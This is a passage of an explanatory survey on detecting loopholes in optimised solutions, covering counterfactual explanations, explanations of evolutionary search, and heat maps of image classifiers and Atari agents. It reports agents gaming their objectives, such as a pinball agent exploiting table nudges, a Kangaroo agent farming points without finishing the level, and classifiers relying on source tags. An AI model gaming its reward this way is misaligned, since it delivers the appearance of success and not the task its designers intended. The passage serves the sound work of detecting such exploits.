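The question "What would have to change for the vinegar to drop out?" has more than one meaning. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) defines weak, strong and relative counterfactuals. Each starts with a desired property of the solution and a list of the numbers that may change. The table applies all three to round one, where the desired property is a diet without vinegar.

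| Kind | What must be true after the change | Example in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one best diet has no vinegar | Vinegar's listed water rises to 88.6 g, where vinegar and bouillon tie |
| Strong | Every best diet has no vinegar | Vinegar's listed water rises above 88.6 g |
| Relative | Some diet without vinegar scores at least a chosen fraction of the original score (here, all of it) | Bouillon's calories fall from 170 to 19.4 |

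A strong counterfactual may have no smallest version. In this example, any amount of water above the tie works, so a smaller amount that also works always exists. Kurtz and colleagues think this lack of a minimum probably caused the numerical problems in their experiments.

The relative counterfactual is unusual among the explanations used to find loopholes. Correcting the false entry for vinegar's water content doesn't change the score of a diet without vinegar, so no change to that entry can satisfy the definition. The example in the table instead changes a correct entry for bouillon.

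Unfortunately, relative counterfactuals are also by far the easiest to compute. For a weak counterfactual, the new solution must be the best one for the new numbers. This condition multiplies unknown numbers by unknown quantities, which makes the search hard. A relative counterfactual needs only a solution that is good enough. A change of variables that treats price times quantity as one unknown then often turns the search into a convex problem, which solvers handle well.

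Kurtz and colleagues tested all three kinds of counterfactual on a food-aid problem with five suppliers. Each supplier asked what she would have to change to sell at least 100 g of beans and 250 g of wheat. Relative counterfactuals took a fraction of a second to compute. Weak ones took up to a minute when only prices could change, and reached the one-hour time limit when the nutrients could change too. The results for strong counterfactuals were so unstable that the paper leaves them out.

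Counterfactuals can fail to give a supplier what she wants, as a smaller version with two suppliers shows. The second supplier wanted to sell beans and rice. The relative counterfactual cut her price for wheat from 500 to 29, and the best basket then contained her wheat but neither her beans nor her rice. The weak counterfactual cut her prices for beans and rice by around 90%. This produced a tie, and the solver still bought everything from her competitor. The researchers found no strong counterfactual in two hours.

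I expect the weak version to be the most useful for loopholes, since a tie is enough to show which number the solution depends on. It is also easy to check by solving the changed problem with and without the wanted property and seeing whether the best scores are equal.

### Whole-number problems and recent work

Many practical problems involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a clinic. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* that deciding whether a weak or strong counterfactual exists is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one constraint can change. Roughly speaking, the question would probably remain hard even with a machine that solved any whole-number optimisation problem instantly. Checking one proposed change requires solving such problems, and the number of possible changes can be enormous.

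They also developed exact methods for a single changeable constraint and tried them on 960 small problems. Each problem was to choose, from at most 40 items, the cheapest set that reached a required total weight. The numbers in the constraint could change by up to 5%. The methods found the smallest counterfactual in 668 cases and reported that none existed in 250. The other 42 were unresolved after ten hours. Where a counterfactual existed, it changed the weights by only 0.25% on average. A tiny change can therefore alter a proper solution, so a solution that depends on one number isn't necessarily an exploit.

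*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) presents a faster method that does not guarantee the smallest change. The method generates many altered versions of a problem, checks which are weak counterfactuals, and fits a decision tree to the results. It then searches the promising regions for a counterfactual closer to the original numbers. On 125 problems where both approaches found an answer, the median time fell from 989 seconds to 21, and the median change was less than 3% larger. The method also handles several changeable constraints, and it found counterfactuals for 82 of 100 problems about where to open facilities for 50 customers.

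A heuristic search cannot show that no counterfactual exists. In round two, the reason to look beyond the data was that no plausible correction to them would remove the bouillon. A heuristic's failure to find such a correction is much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

Local explanation methods instead change the numbers slightly many times, solve each version and fit a simple formula to the results. Fitting a separate formula for each quantity can produce nonsense. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives a two-variable example in which both formulas looked reasonable, but together they predicted a solution that used 11.7 units of a resource with a limit of 10. The paper's method, CLEMO, fits all the formulas together and penalises predictions that break the constraints or disagree with the predicted score. It needs a mathematical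 statement of the problem but doesn't depend on how the solver works, so it can also explain heuristics that don't guarantee the best solution.

Even a coherent local explanation can misjudge the effect of a large data error. Near round one's solution, each gram of water added to vinegar's entry lowers the score by 75. Extrapolating to the true figure of 96 g gives a score of 300, but the actual score is 856 because the solver switches to bouillon before the entry reaches 96 g. A method that changes every entry by a few per cent has a different problem: it leaves vinegar's zero at zero, so its explanation omits the faulty number.

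Other recent work applies these ideas to particular fields or explains the results in words. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) deals with electricity networks and describes most research on explaining optimisation as very recent. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model a graph of the reasons for a result, such as a recommended degree plan. The graph made the written explanations more complete and easier to read, but the researchers have not yet studied whether students find them useful.

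Most of these methods are for people affected by a decision, such as a supplier who wants to know what price would win a contract. The experiments on counterfactuals measure how quickly a method finds a change and how small that change is. They don't measure whether a reader would notice that the objective itself was wrong, which is harder than the vinegar example may suggest.

In round three, bread drops out of the diet if its listed water rises from 36 g to more than 50 g. In round one, vinegar drops out if its listed water rises from 0 g to more than 88.6 g. The two explanations have the same form, and the correct entry for bread is much closer to its threshold than the false entry for vinegar. The method can identify the number or constraint responsible, but a person has to know that it is wrong and, when the fault is a missing constraint, has to think of that constraint. For example,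 Dantzig was a leading expert in linear programming, but he found out about the salt by tasting it.

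## Explaining solutions found by evolutionary search

A linear-programming solver can return shadow prices and reduced costs along with its solution, but an evolutionary algorithm usually returns only the solution and its score. The genetic algorithm, a common type, starts with a population of random solutions, scores them and picks the better ones as parents. It makes new solutions by mixing pairs of parents and changing a few values at random. It then scores those and repeats the process, often for hundreds of generations, without establishing why one solution beats another.

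Some features of the winning solution may also do nothing. Selection acts on whole solutions, so a useless value that occurs alongside a useful one can spread through the population with it, an effect known as hitch-hiking. Someone looking at the solution can't easily tell the useless values from the useful ones. Singh, Brownlee and Cairns (2022), in *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic*, give both hitch-hiking and the risk of loopholes as reasons for explaining such solutions.

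### A ward that scores best when closed

Suppose a hospital uses a genetic algorithm to plan a day on one ward. Three yes/no variables record whether each shift has a nurse, and each staffed shift earns one point. A fourth records whether the ward is closed. A closed ward should earn nothing, but a mistake in the scoring program gives it four points regardless of staffing.

| Shifts staffed | Ways to choose them | Score if open | Score if closed |
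|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The best proper solution is an open ward with all three shifts staffed, which scores 3. All eight solutions with a closed ward beat it. The algorithm could return any of the eight, such as the one that staffs the first and third shifts but not the second. A manager might then waste time looking for a problem with the second shift, even though staffing doesn't affect the score when the ward is closed.

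The simplest explanation splits the score into its terms. If s is the number of staffed shifts, and c is 1 for a closed ward and 0 for an open one, the faulty objective is

f = (1 − c)s + 4c.

For the returned solution, the staffing term is 0 and the closure term is 4, so the entire score comes from closing the ward. This breakdown takes one line of arithmetic, but it requires an objective written as separate terms, which a simulator's score may not have.

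*Use of a genetic algorithm in university scheduling* (Bensky and Saunders, 2025) describes this kind of explanation in real use. The algorithm assigns professors to classes in a university physics department. Each professor's timetable gets a total penalty with seven terms, including terms for 8 a.m. starts, gaps between classes and unfilled teaching units. The program prints a sentence about each term, so a professor can see, for example, that a week with 10 hours of teaching has 7.5 hours of gaps. In a test with 52 professors and 155 classes, the algorithm placed 149 classes.

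Listing the terms also makes it easier to look for trivial solutions. For example, giving a professor no classes avoids every penalty for early starts, gaps and unwanted courses. The penalty for unfilled units is the main safeguard against an empty timetable, so it must be large enough to prevent one.

The printed explanations cover only what is in the objective, so they didn't mention two problems that people found when they reviewed finished timetables. Some timetables had long runs of back-to-back classes, and some made professors change rooms between consecutive classes when a simple swap would have let them stay. Bensky and Saunders now run about six separate searches on each finished timetable, and the search for room swaps often finds around ten.

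### Fitting a simple model to the solutions tried

When the score has no separate terms, explanations can also come from the solutions that the algorithm tried. Engineers can use these solutions to train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the score from the variables. They normally use a surrogate to save time when the real score is slow to compute, but it can also show which variables matter.

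The simplest surrogate is a weighted sum. The best fit to all 16 ward solutions is

predicted score = 0.75 + 0.5 × (number of staffed shifts) + 2.5 × (1 if closed).

The weights are average effects. Closed wards average 4 points and open wards average 1.5, a difference of 2.5. Staffing a shift adds 1 point to an open ward and nothing to a closed one, so it adds 0.5 on average.

The positive sign of closure's weight is the evidence of a fault, because closing a ward should never earn points. Closure should have a large effect even in a correct program. If the program gave closed wards no points, as it should, the average effects would be 0.5 for each shift and −1.5 for closure. A chart of importance without signs would therefore put closure first whether or not the program was faulty.

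The weighted sum isn't entirely faithful either, because it predicts that staffing a shift adds half a point even when the ward is closed. This prediction is easy to check here with the real objective. Changing any shift in the returned solution leaves its score at 4, while reopening the ward lowers it to 2.

Singh and colleagues use a more flexible surrogate and probe it around the best solution found. They flip each variable in turn and record how the predicted score changes and which value was better. They tested this on four standard functions of 100 yes/no variables, with a population of 100 evolved for 100 generations. They already knew the structure of each function, so they could compare charts of the results with that structure.

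A surrogate trained only on the first generation gave noisy charts. For one function, which awards a point whenever two neighbouring values differ, the variables should have had roughly equal importance, but random noise obscured this. Training on all generations gave more even importance values and a clearer alternating pattern.

The results also reflected the search's mistakes. In the Trap5 function, each group of five variables scores highest when all five are 1, but otherwise scores better the more zeros it has. The algorithm had settled on zeros for some of the variables, and the surrogate's chart showed those zeros as the better values. Surrogate importance therefore describes what worked in the search, which may not be the best the objective allows.

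This could hide a loophole. Suppose the ward algorithm runs until every solution in its population has a closed ward. They all score 4, so a surrogate trained only on that population gives every variable a weight of zero, including the one responsible for that score. Training the surrogate on solutions from the whole run avoids this if some of them had an open ward.

### Patterns that carry the score

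Some variable values raise the score only in combination, and a list of single variables can miss this. In *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions*, Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) therefore look for partial solutions, patterns that fix some variables and leave the others free. They judge each pattern against a reference population of solutions with known scores.

A good pattern has high simplicity (many free variables) and high mean fitness (the average score of the solutions that match it). It should also have high atomicity, which means that its fixed values belong together. To calculate atomicity, subtract the lowest score in the population from every score, and let p(x) be the share of all remaining points that solutions matching pattern x earn. The contribution of a fixed value k is then

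p(x) × log[ p(x) / (p(k alone) × p(x without k)) ].

This is positive when k and the rest of the pattern together earn more points than expected from their separate shares. The pattern's atomicity is the smallest contribution of any of its fixed values, so a single value that doesn't belong lowers it.

The table gives these measures for some patterns in the ward example, with all 16 solutions as the reference population and natural logarithms.

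| Pattern | Average score | Free variables | Atomicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Closed, first shift unstaffed | 4 | 2 | 0.035 |
| Closed, first shift staffed | 4 | 2 | −0.032 |
| First shift staffed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three shifts staffed | 3.5 | 1 | −0.002 |

Solutions that match "closed" average 4, compared with 2.75 for all solutions. Fixing a shift as well does not raise the average, so closure alone is enough for the top score. Solutions that staff all three shifts, as the hospital wanted, average only 3.5, and one of the two has a closed ward, which raises that average.

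Atomicity is always zero for a pattern with one fixed value, but it is higher for "closed, first shift unstaffed", even though the empty shift does nothing for a closed ward. It is higher because closed wards earn 80% of the points among solutions with the first shift unstaffed, compared with 73% among all solutions. Catalano and colleagues rescale the three measures to run from 0 to 1 and average them. If we do this over every pattern with at least one fixed value, the longer pattern scores 0.88 and "closed" scores 0.82. The manager would still see the closed ward at the top of the list, but with the irrelevant detail that the first shift is unstaffed.

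Catalano and colleagues tested their method on three artificial problems with 15 to 25 yes/no variables, where they knew which patterns it should find. A run succeeded only if all of those patterns were among the 50 or fewer it returned. The best version started with every variable free and fixed one value at a time. With 10,000 random solutions as the reference population, it succeeded in 100%, 94% and 93% of runs on the three problems. A standard genetic algorithm searching for the same patterns never succeeded. The method is slow because scoring a pattern took roughly 50 to 100 times as long as scoring a solution.

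Evolving the reference population beforehand made the results worse on the hardest problem, a version of the trap function, where ten generations of evolution cut the success rate from 93% to 51%. The researchers suggest that this was caused by hitch-hiking, in which evolution spreads useless values along with good ones.

Sample size may explain why this seems to contradict the surrogate study, where using every generation worked better than using only the first. Singh and colleagues had only 100 random solutions for 100 variables, whereas Catalano and colleagues had 10,000 for at most 25. A large random sample is probably better than an evolved one for separating useful values from hitch-hikers, if scoring it is feasible.

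Random samples are likely to miss loopholes that need many particular values. Among 10,000 random solutions, about 313 will match any given pattern of five yes/no values, but only about 10 will match a pattern of ten. For a pattern of twenty, the expected number is 0.01. The sample will almost certainly miss an exploit that needs twenty particular values, even though evolution might build it up step by step. To find such an exploit, a reviewer needs the evolved solutions, even though they include hitch-hikers, which are values that spread only because they occurred alongside useful ones.

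### Shared features and the path of the search

Comparing the best solutions with each other is a simpler way to remove hitch-hikers. The ward is closed in all eight top-scoring solutions, but each shift is staffed in only four of them, so closure is the only feature they share. Catalano and colleagues describe a related idea, the backbone, which is the set of values common to all the best solutions of a problem. Kalyanmoy Deb and Aravind Srinivasan proposed innovization, a method for finding design principles shared by good solutions that make different trade-offs between objectives.

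The solutions should come from separate runs, because those from a single run may all have inherited a value that doesn't affect the score. If ten independent runs each return a closed ward with random staffing, and each shift has two equally likely settings, the chance that all ten agree on a particular shift is 1 in 512. Comparing the best solutions with poor ones also helps, because a feature they all share cannot explain why some score higher.

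Another approach is to track which variables changed as the score improved. Fyvie, McCall and Christie (2025), in *Towards Explainable Metaheuristics*, record every population in a run and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the solutions vary most. Each direction is a weighted mix of the variables. They calculate how much each variable contributed to each generation's average position along a direction. They also count how many variables are on the side of their average associated with better scores. They mark the generations at which the run has made 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of its total improvement to see whether different variables mattered at different stages.

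In a small version of this, the ward's first generation contains all 16 solutions and its second contains the eight best. The share of closed wards rises from half to all, while the share with any given shift staffed stays at half, so the average solution moves only towards closure. Someone who looked only for the direction with the most variation would pick out the shifts instead, because across the 24 recorded solutions each shift has a variance of 0.25 and closure has a variance of 0.22.

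The search path can also contain a proper solution. If closed wards were rare at the start, the best score might climb to 3 as the algorithm filled the shifts, then jump to 4 when a random change closed the ward. The populations just before the jump would include the fully staffed open ward the hospital wanted.

Fyvie and colleagues ran each of four search algorithms 100 times on each of 24 standard ten-variable functions. They report that certain groups of variables consistently drove the major improvements. Like the surrogate and partial-solution studies, this one used benchmark functions whose properties the researchers already knew. None of the three studies involved a real or planted loophole, so they offer only indirect evidence that these methods would reveal an exploit.

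### Taking a solution apart

The best evidence that explanations can expose an evolved exploit comes from researchers who examined a puzzling solution by hand. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying how learning a new task can destroy older knowledge when they found the networks that exploited the alternation of food and poison. Lehman and colleagues recount that the clue was how few connections the best networks had.

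In a simulated network, information travels only along the connections, so the output cannot depend on an input that has no path to it. The sparse wiring was therefore strong evidence against the intended explanation, even before anyone knew the real one. Closer analysis then showed that the network was reversing its last response. This rule is right every time after the first when the objects alternate, but it would be right only about half the time if they appeared in random order.

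Explaining how a solution works can still leave it unclear whether the solution is an exploit. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism scored perfectly because its code contained a step counter that stopped it at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as an elegant and legitimate solution. But the counter would stop the organism in the wrong place on a longer trail, much as the networks would fail with shuffled food. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on whether the organisms were supposed to handle other trails.

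A suspected exploit can also turn out to be a valid solution. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for forwarding a chosen input signal, and the set seemed too small to do the job. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the rules passed a test of every possible case. The solution was so short because it relied on the order in which the program evaluated its rules. People can at least read an evolved program, such as a software repair, in this way because it is text.

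Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly. It occupied a 10 × 10 array of cells, many of which had no visible connection to the part that produced the output. Thompson assumed that these cells did nothing and disabled them, but the circuit then performed worse.

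To find out which cells mattered, he could hold a cell at a constant value and see whether performance changed. For many cells it did not, so they were unnecessary. Holding some other cells constant did affect performance, even though no path connected them to the working part of the circuit. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic coupling between the elements.

The wiring diagram was therefore a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Missing connections had been reliable evidence in the food networks because information had no other route through the simulation. On a real chip, signals can also travel through effects that the diagram leaves out. For a physical solution, disabling a part and measuring the result is safer than assuming from the diagram that the part does nothing.

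Thompson's circuit also worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. Lehman and colleagues treat it as a valid solution, and it did perform the task Thompson set. But it would be an exploit for a manufacturer who wanted to copy the design onto thousands of chips, because it was tested on one chip in one room.

### What engineers ask explanations to cover

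*Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (Stegherr, Heider and colleagues, 2026) reports what specialists would need before using evolutionary search on five problems. These are modelling a robot arm that draws with a pen, placing patches of fibre in composite parts, shaping a hole in a loaded plate, and reconstructing two kinds of medical image.

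All five specialists wanted explanations. For every problem except the plate, they wanted the result explained, such as how each variable influenced it and whether repeated runs agreed. For the fibre patches, the plate and one of the imaging problems, they wanted to know how the search had reached the result. Several asked how much of the search space the algorithm had explored.

Two of the requests are close to what a search for loopholes requires. Engineers have some intuition about where fibre patches should go, and they want a convincing explanation for any layout that contradicts it. For the plate, a neural network estimates the stresses, and its errors could make a bad shape look good, so the specialists want promising shapes checked with a slower, more accurate simulation. They also suggest a minimum area for the hole, to rule out the trivial solution of shrinking it until it vanishes.

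However, they justify explanations mainly as a way to build trust in the algorithm and its results. Singh and colleagues likewise hope that explanations will give users more confidence. This aim differs slightly from finding exploits, and the two can conflict. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might lead users to trust a solution they shouldn't, so the fact that a method reassures people is poor evidence that it would reveal a loophole.

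Stegherr and colleagues found that existing techniques could meet many of the specialists' requests, but knew of no case where anyone had used them on complex real problems like these. A fibre structure typically has 100 to 1,000 patches, each with two coordinates and an angle, which makes 300 to 3,000 variables. The tests of surrogates, partial solutions and search paths used only 10 to 100 variables.

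## Explaining image classifiers and game-playing agents

A neural network that plays Atari games from the screen takes in 28,224 brightness values at a time (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels). Unlike the named variables in a fibre structure, a single brightness value means little on its own. Training such a network is still a search for a high score, but the solution is a long list of weights that nobody can read. Researchers therefore usually explain the trained network's decisions one at a time, using heat maps that highlight the parts of the picture that influenced each decision.

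The best-known examples date from 2018 and 2019 and involve systems that are now obsolete. Much of the work since then has been about when heat maps can be trusted.

### How to make a heat map

One method hides part of the picture and measures how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, hid each part by blurring it. Painting a grey square over it would have added new edges, which the network might react to.

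Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. Multiplying pixel by pixel, the altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A.

The network gives each possible action a number before turning these numbers into probabilities. If u holds the numbers for the real frame and u′ those for the altered one, the importance of the chosen point is

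S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)², summed over the actions a.

If a blur changes the numbers for three actions from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, the score for that point is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 by 80 pixel frame.

The other method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used it on both image classifiers and game-playing agents. If neuron i contributed zᵢⱼ to the input of neuron j in the next layer, it receives the same proportion of that neuron's share R:

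Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The shares of the output that are passed back to the pixels add up to the whole output. Suppose a network gives a picture a horse score of 10, with 8 points coming through one neuron and 2 through another. The first neuron got three quarters of its input from a caption in the corner and the rest from the outline of a horse, so 6 of its points go to the caption and 2 to the outline. The second neuron responded only to the outline, so its 2 points bring the outline's share to 4.

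The share of the output credited to part of an image can differ from the effect of removing that part. Suppose a network passes on only the stronger of two signals, 5 from the caption and 4 from the outline. The backward pass assigns all 5 points to the caption, but hiding the caption lowers the output only to 4. Hiding the outline changes nothing, although the outline alone would produce nearly the same output. Heat maps from the two methods would both be correct, but a reader could draw the wrong conclusion from either.

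### The source tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that works from statistics of small image patches. The other was a deep neural network that had already learned from a much larger collection of pictures. On horses they did about equally well, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures that contain a horse above those that don't.)

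The network's heat maps were brightest on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the older classifier's heat maps were brightest on a small tag in the bottom left corner that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Tags appeared in both the training and test pictures, so relying on them raised the test score. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing this.

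This is an accidental regularity in the evaluator, like the alternation of food and poison that Ellefsen and his colleagues found. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The researchers then edited the pictures, which gave much stronger evidence than a bright patch in the corner of a heatmap. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, so it had depended on the tag for that picture. The network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier's output changed from car to horse, which showed that it could go wrong even with no horse present.

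Boats are a less clear case. The older classifier recognised them mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Unlike a source tag in a picture of a horse, water is a legitimate clue to what the picture shows. Whether relying on it is a fault depends on whether the classifier has to recognise boats out of the water.

### Finding a fault by grouping the maps

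Looking through thousands of heat maps takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar maps automatically. It shrinks every map to the same small size, for example 20 by 20, and links each map to those most like it. It then groups maps that have many links to each other and few to the rest.

In the simplest version, W is a table with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for each unlinked pair. D is a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The number of zero eigenvalues of L = D − W is the number of completely separate groups. For example, if two maps are bright on a tag, two are bright on a horse, and the only links are within each pair, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, and the jump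 after the second value still indicates two groups. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

The method found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. The maps focused on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition in another. In the remaining two groups, the maps focused on the source tag, with one group for portrait pictures and the other for landscape pictures.

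The method also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two models. A small group of its heat maps for aeroplanes was bright along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps above and below wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. Bright edges are easier to dismiss on one map than when a whole group of maps shares them.

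The researchers also tested this suspicion by filling the padding in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it less than random plain colours did. Adding strips of a suitable plain colour to pictures without aeroplanes raised the aeroplane score. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes, so a reviewer who checked only what contributed most to each decision would have missed its use of the padding.

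Grouping also has limits. The older classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by plain background in the upper half of the picture, but this was much less apparent from the eigenvalues. If a classifier made the same mistake on every picture, there would be no separate group to notice.

The heat maps also indicated that only the older classifier relied on hurdles to find horses, while the network responded to the jumping horse and the rider's knees. Without the maps, the network might have seemed to rely on hurdles too, because both classifiers were better at finding horses in pictures that contained them.

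### A pinball agent that ignored the flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played the Atari game *Video Pinball* better than people do. Its heat maps were bright on the ball and the scoring targets, but not on the flippers, which a player normally uses to keep the ball on the table. The agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, but not hard or often enough to trigger a tilt. It sent the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. It then moved the ball to a passage at the top left and kept sending it through for more points.

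Lapuschkin and colleagues accept nudging the table as a way to play an Atari pinball game. It would be an exploit for anyone using the game to train a robot for a real pinball machine, which would probably declare a tilt after a few strong nudges.

They argue that it is hard to tell from watching that the agent ignores the flippers, but counting its button presses would probably have been an easier way to show this. The heat maps were more useful for seeing what the agent kept track of. They were bright on the icons that count passes through the right-hand passage until the fourth pass, when the left-hand passage became bright instead.

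### Agents with the answers on the screen

In the pinball study, nobody knew beforehand what the heat maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this problem with a planted loophole, which experimenters add on purpose to check whether a method finds it.

Researchers trained agents to copy the moves of a strong player in *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. For some agents, a few pixels at the top of the screen showed the strong player's most likely next move. For the control agents, those pixels were random. After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the heat maps differed clearly in all three games, because the agents with useful hints relied on the hint pixels.

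The researchers then showed 31 university students videos of two *Breakout* agents, one of each kind, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The students watched the plain videos first and then the same videos with heat maps. The table gives numbers of students, calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
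| The agent with useful hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Seven more students were right with the maps than without them. The strength of this evidence depends on how many students switched to the correct answer and how many switched away from it, which the published totals don't show. If seven switched to it and none switched away, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 1.6% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure is about 9%.

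The design has other weaknesses. Everyone saw the maps second, so some students may have improved simply because they watched the agents again. All judged the same pair of agents, so the result may not apply to other games or faults. The fault was also unusually easy to recognise, since the hint pixels were plainly not part of the game. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent after seeing the maps. The study makes it plausible that heat maps help people who aren't experts, but it doesn't show how much they would help someone who didn't know whether there was a fault to find.

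### Two accounts of *Pong*

In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not reach. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the heat maps were bright mainly on the agent's own paddle and barely on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves, which worked because the ball and the opponent behaved predictably.

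The maps are consistent with this account but do not prove it. The method blurs only the newest frame, and this agent had a memory of earlier ones. If the agent had worked out the ball's path a few frames before, it could have moved its paddle into place without seeing the ball again, and the map might have looked the same. Changing the ball's path or the opponent's behaviour might have shown which explanation was right, but the researchers did not report such a test.

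Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent that people can inspect without a heat map. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, which in these experiments came from the game's memory. From this list it calculates named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these quantities, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move.

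In *Pong*, the tree chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable guide. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle would make almost the same moves, and get almost the same score, as one that follows the ball.

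The researchers then hid the opponent while it kept playing. The table gives the average winning margin in a game to 21 points. People averaged 14.6 and random play averaged −20.7.

| Agent | Ordinary *Pong* | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based agent | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| Ordinary deep network | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| Concept-based agent without the opponent in its inputs | 17.5 | Still able to play |

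The last row shows that the agent can play the game without seeing the opponent. It also suggests a simple fix, since removing one object from the inputs made the agent rely on something else.

However, an agent might fail merely because the screen looks unfamiliar with a paddle missing. A second variant avoids this problem by keeping everything visible but stopping the opponent's paddle after it returns the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a later paper from an overlapping team, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report that performance also dropped in this variant. This is better evidence that the agents had been using the paddle as a stand-in for the ball.

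Heat maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect from a good player. They correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not why, and people also watch the opponent to decide where to aim. The decision tree showed why the paddle mattered, but only for the concept-based agent. Only the altered games showed that the deep networks had a similar weakness.

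Greydanus and colleagues' account of *Pong* need not conflict with that of Delfosse and colleagues, because the two describe different agents. Delfosse and colleagues used a version of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, which would disrupt a memorised series of moves. Their agents also saw only the last few frames and had no memory of earlier ones. Further tests would be needed to tell whether Greydanus and colleagues' 2018 agent also relied on the opponent's paddle.

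Delfosse and colleagues also report a loophole in the reward itself. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but she can earn more points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor. The concept-based agent learned to punch monkeys and averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. It completed the level when given an extra reward for progress towards the joey. In this case, anyone who watched the agent play could have seen the problem.

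### The objection to stories told from heat maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had made in 11 papers based on heat maps of game-playing agents. In all 46, the researchers interpreted bright areas as the focus of the agent's attention, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was just more heat maps from other runs of the game.

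Some of the claims would be hard to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues also tested three explanations of their own, using copies of Atari games in which they could move objects and change other details. Unlike these changes, blurring can produce screens that the game would never show.

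In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. A bright tunnel on a heat map suggests that the agent is aiming there, and if it is, the brightness should move with the tunnel. But Atrey and colleagues found that the tunnel became less bright when they shifted the wall to the left and brighter when they shifted it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original pattern.

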